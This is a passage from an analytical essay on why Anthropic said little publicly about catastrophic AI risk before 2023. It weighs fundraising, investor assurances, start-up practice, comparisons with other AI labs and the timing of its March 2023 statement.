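If the FTX money arrived in late 2021, Anthropic already had most of its funds when Amodei spoke against hype on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2022, and when he decided that summer to keep Claude private. If he stayed quiet in 2022 to win over investors, it would have been for a later round.

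Bankman-Fried also had less control than the size of his stake suggests. Tallinn later wrote in an online discussion that FTX had bought non-voting shares, after Anthropic was well under way. The cover pages of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 do not mention either early round, but they describe a class of non-voting shares held mostly by the company's business partners. Anthropic has evidently been willing to take a lot of money without giving investors a vote.

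### Would talk of catastrophe have scared investors off?

The simplest form of the fundraising explanation is that Anthropic said little about danger to avoid alarming ordinary investors. A venture capitalist who hears a founder say the product might end civilisation may worry about lawsuits, regulation, or the founder one day refusing to sell it. If this explains the quiet, we would expect most of the early investors to have been people who did not share the founders' fears. We would also expect the founders to have avoided the subject wherever such people might hear them, and to have become more careful as they turned to more conventional sources of money.

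Such investors certainly existed. Tallinn wrote that venture capitalists and Silicon Valley technologists tend to deny that AI threatens humanity's survival. He thought this was mainly because, outside AI, people almost never worry that a start-up might do more harm than good. He recalled an event in San Francisco where the heads of leading technology companies said they wanted to create lots of "externalities" (effects on people outside a transaction), as if these could only be good.

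But the founders did not raise their first money from people like that. Tallinn was sure they could have raised an equivalent sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. He guessed that they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, the founders chose investors to suit their plans, which is roughly the opposite of the fundraising explanation.

Tallinn had an interest in saying that Anthropic could have found the money anyway, because his investment would then have done less to speed up AI. He was answering people who asked why someone so worried about AI would invest in it. But he led the round, so he was in a position to know, and, as he pointed out, several companies founded by other former OpenAI staff have raised venture capital from the start.

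Some of the people Anthropic approached were worried enough to hesitate or refuse. One person who declined to invest wrote that he hadn't wanted to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of a catastrophe. He also feared that owning a stake would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn said that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate too. Around that time he discussed the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI. Anthropic could not have reassured such people by avoiding the subject of catastrophe, because they worried that the company might help to cause one.

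Schmidt may have been a more ordinary investor, and Anthropic may have had others like him in mind for later. The bland wording of its two funding announcements would have suited such investors. But Amodei had talked about catastrophe on a podcast that any of them could easily have found. The company also spoke more openly about danger just as it began to need much more money. It published its views on catastrophe in March 2023 and raised another round that May, at a valuation of nearly $5 billion (Fortune 2023, citing TechCrunch).

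The founders may have had good reason to be nervous about investors in 2021, whereas after ChatGPT investors may have been too excited for anything to put them off. No known document or witness from the early funding rounds supports this explanation.

### Restraint as a credential

A more plausible version of the explanation starts from what the early investors wanted. People who fear a race between AI developers would prefer to fund a company that promises not to start one, so Anthropic's lack of hype and its caution about showing off its models would have appealed to them.

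If this version is right, we would expect the company to have been most restrained about the things its investors feared, such as releasing powerful models or boasting about them. We would also expect it to have told those investors about its restraint, perhaps in more detail than it told the public, and to have become less restrained once the money was coming from people with other priorities.

Anthropic's early investors fit this description well. Grigera Naón, drawing on the New York Times, reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei moved in the same technology circles and both worried about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI.

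The same reputation could have attracted staff. Tallinn wasn't sure, but he thought it plausible that citing like-minded investors helped Anthropic make its first hires. Engineers who worried about AI would presumably rather work for a company that wasn't racing, and in 2021 Anthropic may have found good engineers harder to get than money.

Even if this version is true, it gives Anthropic much less reason to keep quiet about danger than about how good its models were. People who had spent years paying for AI safety research had no obvious objection to an essay on why that research was needed. Some of them may have feared that warnings would advertise how powerful AI could become, but none of the known accounts of these investors mentions this.

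### What people say Amodei told them

The best evidence that Anthropic presented its restraint as a reason to trust it is a set of private assurances, most of them known only secondhand. They became a public controversy in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. Some people who followed AI safety thought this broke a promise.

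Moskovitz was apparently among those who believed Anthropic had promised not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Participants in online discussions said he had understood this from Amodei, and one of them had read Moskovitz's own statement of it before someone took it down. A critic of the company later wrote, without identifying sources, that Nishad Singh had the same impression and that Anthropic's leaders had told other investors and job candidates much the same. The public evidence for all of this is hearsay, and nobody has published a recording or letter that would settle what Amodei said.

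A commenter in the 2024 discussion described talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. The commenter understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public access only to its second-best models, waiting for another company to release something better before catching up. This would let Anthropic avoid adding to a race without falling so far behind that it no longer mattered. The commenter thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy.

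This conversation took place about a month before ChatGPT came out, when Anthropic had Claude but had not released it. If the commenter remembered it correctly, Amodei was already describing the policy Anthropic was following, before he could have known what a chatbot would be worth. That supports his later account of why he held Claude back. But the commenter wrote this almost a year and a half later, when the order of events was common knowledge, and gave an impression of the policy without quoting Amodei.

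The commenter also gave no sign of having been an investor, so Amodei probably wasn't asking for money. He may have been explaining what he really intended. He may also have wanted the good opinion of someone influential in AI safety, which was useful to Anthropic because it recruited from that field.

Some Anthropic employees denied that there had ever been a commitment. One, who joined in 2023, had tried to work out the company's strategy before joining and never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. The employee thought Anthropic meant to improve its models' capabilities for the sake of safety research and to think carefully about when to release them. Others told a critic that holding back from the frontier might have been a priority in practice for a while, but had never been an explicit policy.

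Another participant replied that a different employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee saw a quotation from that person in a private message and disagreed, saying it referred only to general thoughts about strategy. Because the message stayed private, others can't judge which interpretation is right.

Another possibility is that Amodei promised only to stay near the frontier and his listeners heard a stronger promise. He had said publicly that Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the frontier without racing ahead. A company can match the world's best model, or even slightly surpass it, without clearly breaking that promise. When Patel interviewed him in August 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration, but that once it happened "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

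Part of the dispute comes from the word "frontier", which can mean all existing models or only those the public can use. The commenter described a promise not to *release* the most capable model first. That is narrower than a promise not to *build* it, which would have made little sense for a company whose safety research depended on having very capable models. Someone who heard the narrower promise could easily have repeated it as the broader one.

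Amodei probably did say something encouraging about restraint, since people with different relationships to the company came away with similar impressions. It is much less clear whether he meant it as a commitment. One participant listed the possible explanations: listeners read too much into his words, he communicated carelessly, he changed his mind, he was deliberately vague, or he lied. The surviving evidence doesn't rule out any of these.

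The timing of the assurances is also uncertain, because nobody in the discussion established when Moskovitz and Amodei spoke. If they spoke after May 2021, the conversation can't have persuaded Moskovitz to join the first round, though it may have kept his goodwill.

### Telling salesmanship from caution

A founder will tell worried investors that he doesn't want to start a race whether he fears one or only wants their money. If both kinds of founder are equally likely to say this, Amodei's assurances are no evidence of which kind he was. Investors and founders also choose each other, so Amodei's sincere concern could have been what attracted Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

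Better evidence would come from restraint that investors couldn't see or reward. The decision to hold back Claude might qualify, since Anthropic didn't announce it, but it isn't known whether the company told its investors privately. The commenter who spoke with Amodei that October described Amodei's policy on releases but didn't say whether he had mentioned a finished chatbot.

What Anthropic gave up by holding back its chatbot is some evidence against the fundraising explanation. By the summer of 2022 it already had the FTX money, and a successful chatbot would have attracted plenty of new investors who did not care about a race. A founder interested only in funds would have had to value the continued approval of a small group of worried backers above that new investment. This is not absurd, since one of those backers had just supplied $500 million and might have supplied more, but the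 founder would have had to pass up a chance to raise money soon in the hope of getting more from them later.

In 2023, when Bankman-Fried could no longer fund it, Anthropic still delayed Claude 2, partly over safety. The investors it was courting that year had more reason to want the product early than late.

### From FTX's collapse to the pitch document

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their money and exposed an $8 billion hole in its accounts. Anthropic kept the money from FTX's investment, which it had received about a year earlier. FTX's administrators took over the shares and sold them in 2024 to repay customers, for about $1.34 billion according to Huxiu. But Anthropic lost the person who had provided most of its money until then and might have led another round.

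OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. Around the end of the year Google invested $300 million in Anthropic for an estimated 10 per cent of the company, a deal that the press did not report at the time, according to Fortune. That implied a value of about $3 billion for the company, somewhat less than Bankman-Fried's purchase had implied. The comparison is rough because the 10 per cent is an estimate, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic could get whatever price it wanted that winter. In the same months Anthropic began giving a few business partners limited access to Claude.

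Google was developing its own large models, which made it a strange ally for a company that wanted to avoid a race. Most start-ups would have been eager to announce such a backer, so Anthropic's silence about the deal is hard to explain as an attempt to impress other investors. Google may also have wanted the deal kept quiet.

By the spring of 2023 Anthropic was making a much bolder case for itself. In April, TechCrunch reported on documents it had obtained from the company's pitch for a third funding round. According to the summary in AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend $1 billion, more than it had raised in its first two rounds together, on a model called "Claude-next". The model was meant to be ten times more powerful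 than existing AI and take about 18 months to build.

The prediction in the pitch that caused the most trouble was that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Some of the people who had heard about Amodei's private assurances thought he must have misled either new investors, by telling them Anthropic would win a lead it did not intend to take, or earlier ones, by telling them it would avoid a lead it now wanted.

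The commenter from October 2022 thought the two were compatible, because a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. Suppose that Anthropic and one rival have the two strongest public models, and that each is holding back something better. If a newcomer spends $10 billion to catch up, one of them may promptly release its better model or cut its prices, leaving the newcomer in third place with nothing to sell. Once newcomers understand this, they stop trying. The commenter compared the arrangement to the long contest between the chipmakers Intel and AMD.

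A critic answered that investors would be unlikely to give billions of dollars to a company that had promised never to release a substantially better product than its main competitor. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had raised even more while warning investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". That is a fair point about what investors will tolerate, but "anyone" most naturally includes OpenAI, so it is a stretch to read the line as a prediction about newcomers alone. Start-ups often exaggerate when they ask for money, which might excuse the wording but would also make the document a poor guide to Anthropic's real plans.

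The pitch shows what Anthropic told investors after ChatGPT came out, not what it told Tallinn in 2021. One would expect the change in tone if the company had been adapting its message to its audience all along, but also if its caution had been sincere, since OpenAI had by then started the race.

### Did losing FTX help to end the quiet?

The collapse of FTX may have pushed Anthropic to become more public. Without its largest backer, the company had to seek money from technology companies and venture funds. These investors usually want a company to have customers, and it can't win many with a product it keeps private.

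However, ChatGPT, which appeared less than three weeks later, would have had much the same effect. Evidence that Anthropic changed its plans between 11 and 30 November 2022 would help to separate the two causes, but none has emerged. Knowing how much of the $704 million the company had left would also help.

Anthropic would probably have needed new backers even if FTX had survived. According to Huxiu, Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at more than $10 billion, most of which depended on cryptocurrency prices. The $5 billion that Anthropic wanted in 2023 would have taken up to half of it. Models had become too expensive for the small circle of rich people who feared AI. FTX's bankruptcy may have forced Anthropic to look for new backers a few months sooner.

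Lost funding explains the launch of Claude much better than it explains the statement of beliefs that Anthropic published the same month. A company looking for customers has to show them its product, but it doesn't have to tell them that AI might cause a catastrophe. The investors Anthropic was now approaching were also less likely than Tallinn or Moskovitz to welcome such a statement.

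## Was this ordinary for a young company or an AI safety group?

Anthropic got about as much press as one would expect for a company with a few dozen staff and nothing to sell. Many people who worried about AI before ChatGPT also said little to the general public, because they doubted that warnings would help. But OpenAI had mentioned AI risk on the day it launched, years before it had a product, so a young AI company could speak up. Anthropic also held back a finished chatbot, which is harder to call ordinary.

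### Why start-ups stay out of sight

Founders call working out of public view "stealth mode", and they usually do it to protect an idea or to get a plan right. The business magazine Entrepreneur cited Coravin, a Boston company that sells a wine accessory. Its founders worked on the product for most of a decade under non-disclosure agreements so that nobody would steal the idea. The founder of another company told the magazine that they could have launched a year earlier and bluffed their way through, but wanted a much more specific plan first.

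Research on disclosure gives mixed support to this habit. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) described a study of companies that can make a product by a proven method or a risky, untested one. A company tries the untested method on a small scale, then uses it for a bigger launch if it works and returns to the proven method if it fails. The researchers found that requiring early disclosure can push managers to avoid the untested method, even though it might have turned out better. Privacy may therefore give a company room to experiment.

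On the other hand, Deepak Hegde and Stuart Graham found that 93 per cent of patent applicants chose to publish their inventions before receiving a patent, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Debunks Popular Perception*. Most of these inventors evidently didn't think early publication would seriously harm them. The finding is less relevant to AI companies, which can protect a training method by keeping it secret.

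Desarnauts, writing for founders, thought 99 per cent of start-ups should be completely open. He saw secrecy as justified only to build excitement before a launch or to leave time to change course before there is a product. The second reason could apply to Anthropic, which had said it would concentrate on research.

These reasons help explain why Anthropic said little about Claude, but not why it said little about danger.

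Anthropic was also never in stealth mode in the usual sense, since it announced its name, investors and research plans less than four months after registering in California. Adept, a start-up co-founded by inventors of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), took about as long. Its team had worked together since around December 2021 and appeared in public in April 2022, according to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*.

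### Three announcements in one month

In April 2022, Anthropic, Adept and a London start-up called Conjecture all made announcements that are useful to compare. Anthropic reported its $580 million funding round in the bland technical language described earlier.

Adept announced $65 million in funding and a plan to let people control everyday software by typing what they wanted. Its chief executive, David Luan, had been head of engineering at OpenAI. In a remark reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2022), Luan called Adept's approach "the reverse of most AGI work out there", because it would "keep humans in the driver's seat". He was promoting the approach, and the remark seems to be the closest Adept's launch publicity came to a warning.

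Jack Clark covered Adept's launch a few days later in issue 293 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, grouping the company with a "recent crop of AI startups" that used large models to help people get things done on computers (Clark, 2022). The newsletter gave at least one of Anthropic's founders a regular way to reach the public in 2021 and 2022, so the company can't have stayed quiet for lack of an outlet.

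Conjecture was much more direct. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that its research was informed by "the ultimate problem of aligning superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that it expected advanced AI soon. It was a for-profit company that planned to sell products. Its investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, who also backed Anthropic, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe. Evidently some conventional investors were willing to back a company that talked about superintelligence, though Conjecture didn't say how much any of them had invested.

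But Conjecture planned to publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and it invited questions there. Even for that audience, its rule was "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal review before it shared anything.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in January 2014, was quieter than Anthropic. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis first showed the company's name in public in August 2010, in the corner of a slide at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, writes that Hassabis mainly wanted to talk briefly to Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. When Google bought DeepMind, it still had only a one-page website, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*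 (2014). *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted a report by the technology site Re/code that called the company "secretive".

DeepMind's founders were concerned about the danger. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes a 2011 online interview with Legg, another co-founder, as very candid about the risks. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked about human extinction, he put the chance of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interviewer introduced him as a computer scientist and AI researcher, without mentioning that he had recently helped found a company to build such a system.

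DeepMind also dealt with the problem in private. A source told Hodson that before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement to put any future AGI under the control of an ethics board. The public learned of the board only through a leak, according to The Guardian, and DeepMind would not say who sat on it. Several years after the sale, Hodson reported that DeepMind still thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI.

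DeepMind was also quiet when it was small, had little to sell and got little press, which seems to support the ordinary-practice explanation. But its founders had some of the same fears as Anthropic's. If they stayed quiet because of those fears, Anthropic's silence could be typical and still deliberate.

OpenAI, by contrast, warned publicly about AI risk when it launched in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from backers such as Elon Musk. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". A news report the next day, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), quoted the warning, so it also reached newspaper readers.

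OpenAI's warning took up half a sentence, and the other half was about how much AI might benefit society. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quotes OpenAI as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Still, OpenAI gave its warning before it had a commercial product, which came in 2020, so the lack of one doesn't force a company to keep quiet about danger. OpenAI may have had more reason than Anthropic to seek attention, because it was a non-profit with a public mission and Musk would have attracted reporters anyway.

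OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, saying it was concerned that the last stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Next Web covered the charter on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. Several of Anthropic's founders were working at OpenAI by then, so they had already seen an AI company publish its concern about a race.

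Eight days after that article appeared, Clark testified for OpenAI before a House of Representatives subcommittee. Clark (2018) said he would concentrate on ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI, which he thought would help the United States stay competitive. His 2022 Senate testimony covered very similar themes. Its mild tone therefore probably came more from Clark's usual way of talking to politicians than from any policy of silence at Anthropic.

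| Company | First public appearance | Early statement about grave danger | Main audience for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | August 2010 | 2011, in Legg's interview | People already interested in AI risk |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | December 2015, in its launch announcement | The press and the public |
| Anthropic | May 2021 | 2021, in a research paper; March 2022, on a podcast | AI researchers; people already interested in AI risk |
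| Conjecture | April 2022 | April 2022, in its launch announcement | AI safety researchers |
| Adept | April 2022 | None known from its launch | None |

Five companies are too few to establish a norm, but three of the four that spoke about grave danger did so mainly to specialists. A more recent company, Safe Superintelligence, followed OpenAI's example. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, co-founded it in June 2024 and named it after the problem before it had a product. By then ChatGPT had made the subject much less strange.

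### What safety researchers feared about publicity

AI safety researchers had their own reasons to avoid attention. Conjecture set out some of them in a July 2022 policy on "infohazards", or information that could do harm if it spread. The policy mainly concerned information that might help other developers build AGI sooner, which Conjecture thought could lead to catastrophe.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) required staff to mark each project as secret, private or public. The obvious secrets were code and techniques for training neural networks faster. But Conjecture also wanted to hide that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for this purpose, because that might draw attention to the technique. By the same reasoning, a company with an impressive chatbot would have to hide the chatbot as well as the method used to build it.

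Conjecture also calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 74 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to 21 per cent. The same calculation for the roughly 50 people at Anthropic in the summer of 2022 gives 61 and 8 per cent. This makes the rumoured leak about Claude more believable, but it is not evidence that the leak happened.

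Even Conjecture, one of the most secretive AI safety groups of the period, limited its secrecy policy to information that would make AI more capable. The policy expressly excluded anything that was merely bad for Conjecture's reputation, and it didn't forbid warnings about AI risk.

Conjecture was still nervous about spreading fears about AI. In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published a week before ChatGPT came out, it reported that many people deep in machine learning had never heard strong technical arguments for working on alignment. It hoped that repeated conversations might persuade some of them, but it called this a sensitive area because it didn't want to risk "making someone more enthusiastic about capabilities".

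Anthropic's founders are not known to have argued at the time that talking about the danger could itself speed up AI, but Conjecture's remark shows that people in their field were thinking about this possibility. The worry dated back to at least 2011, when Legg said that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

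Both of them were worried about people who could build AI or pay for it. Voters can't do either, so warning them would seem less dangerous, but a company can't stop investors from reading an essay it publishes for voters.

Others feared that people who gave warnings would look foolish. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought a campaign to slow AI research through regulation would fail because everyone likes scientific progress. He also thought it would lead AI researchers to see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading AI companies.

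### Grace's case for speaking up

The researcher Katja Grace collected and answered these objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. She wrote that people who feared extinction from AI were generally careful not to speed it up, but had mostly dismissed actively slowing it down. She agreed with another writer that the subject was almost taboo. She also acknowledged that she could see only her own part of a large community.

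Her essay was about slowing AI by any means, including several kinds of public warning. She suggested that people could go on television, write opinion pieces or produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. She argued that if the public came to disapprove of dangerous AI research, it would affect people's choice of jobs, companies' policies and eventually laws.

Many of Grace's colleagues thought it was hopeless to try to convince the public about AI risk, but she had found it fairly easy. She had often talked to Uber drivers about it, and a make-up artist in a shop had once given her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI. She suspected that the firmest sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. Her anecdotes count against the assumption that only experts could understand the problem. She admitted that she wasn't confident, though, and the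 anecdotes don't show that strangers would change their votes or pay higher taxes because of AI risk.

Grace also rejected the idea that calling for caution would betray friends at AI companies. Half of the machine-learning researchers in one survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent or more, and Grace presumed that none of them wanted that. Grace added that if a campaign by safety researchers would damage those friendships, people outside the field could run it instead. That option would not have helped Anthropic much, since it was itself an AI company and relied on machine-learning researchers for its staff.

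Some people expected a frightened public to demand clumsy rules. Grace replied that a campaign to slow AI down doesn't need precise rules, because badly designed regulation slows things down anyway. Anthropic had less reason to accept this, because it wanted to train large models to study them, and a vague public fear of AI might have led to rules against training them. It therefore had its own interest in preventing excessive public alarm, though there is no evidence that its founders thought of it this way.

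### When does a warning slow a race?

Many people thought warnings were pointless because some less careful developer would carry on regardless. Grace replied with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1, and anyone who builds alone takes 10 from the other player. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, so each player should build. She then added a chance, *p*, that the technology destroys everything if either player builds it, in which case both lose 10.

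Building alone is now worth −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, and if nobody builds, each player gets 0. If both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*. A player who lets the other build alone loses 10 whatever happens. Each player should still build regardless of what the other does if *p* is below 45 per cent, and should never build if it is above 90 per cent. Between those values, each should do whatever the other does. Grace worked through the case of 50 per cent and concluded that it was far from obvious that AI developers were in an arms race.

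The numbers are invented, but the game also helps to show why a warning might backfire. Suppose a rival thinks the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Building alone is worth 3, so the rival builds. If a warning raises the rival's estimate to 50 per cent, building alone is worth −1, and the rival will hold off as long as everyone else does. But if the same warning also convinces the rival that the prize for winning is 30, building alone is worth 9, and the rival has more reason to build than before the warning.

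A warning is therefore most likely to help when it reaches people who already know how valuable AI could be but underestimate the danger. By 2022 that probably described most of the leading developers, but it was much less true of investors and governments.

The people Grace thanked for discussion or encouragement included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic published its own beliefs less than three months after her essay, though there is no evidence that the essay influenced that decision.

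### Where Anthropic was unusual

Founders of most start-ups don't think their product might cause a catastrophe. Coravin's founders, for example, were afraid that someone would steal their invention. But the belief was common among founders of companies that set out to build AGI, including at least some of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture.

Withholding technology for safety reasons was not new either. In an early description of its mission, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and in 2019 it temporarily held back the full version of GPT-2. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it before ChatGPT came out. However, Google was a huge company with a reputation to protect, and both companies had told the public that their models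 existed.

Anthropic was unusual in holding back a finished chatbot without telling the public it had one. Conjecture avoided that situation by promising not to build models beyond the state of the art. It also published its secrecy rules so that others could hold it to them. In November 2022 it complained that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar.

Ordinary practice doesn't explain this part of Anthropic's record well. A typical start-up might have spent a few more months getting a chatbot ready, but it would be much less likely to delay the launch out of concern that its success might encourage competitors.

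## Why did the quiet end in 2023, and should the company have spoken sooner?

Anthropic probably began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI in March 2023 because ChatGPT had made people interested in the subject. By then a race was under way regardless of what Anthropic said, and the company was about to introduce its own product. It could have published much the same warning in 2021 with little downside, though doing so probably would not have changed much then.

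### What Anthropic wrote in March 2023

The founders had already said on a podcast that AI might threaten humanity. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic told general readers how soon this might happen and what the company would do about it. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Training GPT-3 had taken about 250 times as much computing power as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and Anthropic expected the largest training runs to grow another 1,000-fold in five years. Many of its staff felt that an increase that large could bring AI to human level on most tasks, though the company admitted that this was partly intuition.

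Anthropic gave two reasons to expect trouble. First, people may not be able to supervise a system more competent than they are, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system's goals conflict with theirs, the consequences "could be dire". Second, rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between nations. That disruption might be catastrophic even if the systems did what people wanted.

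The company then described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods of training AI to behave well are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible but a big research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". In an only slightly better scenario, the world might need to halt AI progress while safety researchers caught up.

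This went well beyond anything the company had published before. The closest precedent was half a sentence, in a 2021 paper, about more cautious norms for building larger models. Anthropic was less worried about the present, writing that the systems then available were not an imminent concern.

When Anthropic published its beliefs, it did not say how likely each scenario was. A reader asked about this in a comment thread on a specialist forum. An Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure but thought that opinions inside the company averaged out to something like equal odds across the range. That implies a chance of about one in three that the pessimistic scenario is true, which the employee called "absolutely terrifying".

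The company said it was writing because more people had become aware of progress in AI. Polling supports this. Monmouth University (2023) found in late January that 60 per cent of Americans had heard of products such as ChatGPT, and that 35 per cent had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, up from 12 per cent in 2015.

### From the White House to the Senate

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation", according to the White House (2023). They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic had introduced its first product less than two months earlier. The officials told the companies to be more open with policymakers and the public. The White House summary mentions risks to security, civil rights, privacy and jobs, but does not record what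 Amodei said.

Later that month Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. The organisers wanted to make this worry common knowledge among experts, so that each would know that others shared it and that those others knew this too. Anthropic had been afraid of sounding grandiose, and Amodei risked this much less by signing with his rivals than by speaking alone.

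Anthropic also opened its offices to Roose, the New York Times journalist who found much dread there. In the passage Willison quoted, Roose said that not every conversation was about existential risk. The article soon reached people in Washington. Axios (2023) cited it on the morning of Amodei's first Senate hearing, in a preview that introduced Anthropic as a company known for being slow and careful.

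At that hearing on 25 July, Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" within two or three years (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He based his forecast on three trends. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one or two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or 30- to 400-fold over two years.

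Amodei was no more certain about extinction than he had been in 2022. He told the senators that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real", almost the same words he had used on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The new part of his testimony was about biology. Over the previous six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause harm with biology. They found that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

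He asked for tighter security around chips and models, and for laws requiring every new model to pass safety tests before release. He acknowledged that such tests might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that the slowdown might be necessary. Jack Clark had also asked senators for better testing ten months earlier, but his strongest language was about China.

### Which trigger fits the dates?

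Anthropic published its beliefs 14 weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and in the same month that it introduced Claude. The White House meeting came eight weeks later, so it can't have prompted the statement. But officials had begun to take an interest before that meeting. Amodei mentioned in his testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, raised similar concerns about biology before the Senate on 8 March, the same day Anthropic published.

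Official interest better explains what Amodei did from May to July. The White House and the Senate chose when to hold their meetings, and another organisation wrote the statement on extinction. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, the July hearing was the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Anthropic itself chose to issue the March statement and to give a reporter access, so these are better evidence of what the company wanted.

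Each explanation of the quiet implies something about when it should have ended.

| Explanation | The quiet about danger should end when | How well this fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution, from fear of a race | A race has started anyway | Well, apart from the 14-week wait |
| Caution, to protect credibility | There is better evidence or a readier audience | Well: the public had noticed AI, and the biology study had probably begun |
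| Fundraising, to avoid alarming investors | The company no longer needs their money | Badly: Anthropic was about to seek billions |
| Fundraising, to please worried backers | The money comes from other people | Well for the launch of Claude, badly for the warnings |
| Ordinary practice | The company has a product and reporters call | Well on timing, less well on content |

Under most of these explanations, ChatGPT's release would have ended the quiet, because it started the race, drew the public's attention and created a market for chatbots at the same time. The timing therefore counts against the idea that Anthropic was hiding its fears from investors, but it does little to show whether the company was quiet out of caution or was just following ordinary practice.

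A company introducing its first product has good reason to explain who it is and why customers should trust it, but much less reason to tell them, as Anthropic did, that the technology might prove impossible to control and that the world might have to stop building it. The launch may explain why Anthropic wanted to say something that month, but the founders' beliefs more naturally explain what it said.

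### Did Anthropic owe the public a warning in 2021?

People who know of a danger others can't see usually have some duty to mention it, and the duty is stronger if they are helping to create the danger. Amodei seems to accept something close to this, since he told Perrigo that Anthropic's legal structure let it do the right thing when its business affected people who "didn't consent to that transaction". Nobody outside the company had consented to the risk of a catastrophe, and most people couldn't have objected because they had never heard of it.

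Anthropic's reasoning in 2023 also supports an earlier warning. The company said its whole view of AI might be wrong, but was plausible enough that companies, policymakers and civil society should put serious effort into planning. It added that people are bad at recognising exponential growth in its early stages. Both points hold regardless of ChatGPT and were at least as true in 2021.

The founders could fairly reply that they had been less sure then. In 2019 they thought several obstacles might slow or stop AI, including logical reasoning and multimodality (working with images or sound as well as text). They became more confident as AI overcame some of these obstacles. The biology findings did not exist in 2021 either. But the founders could have published a warning and stated how unsure they were, as they eventually did.

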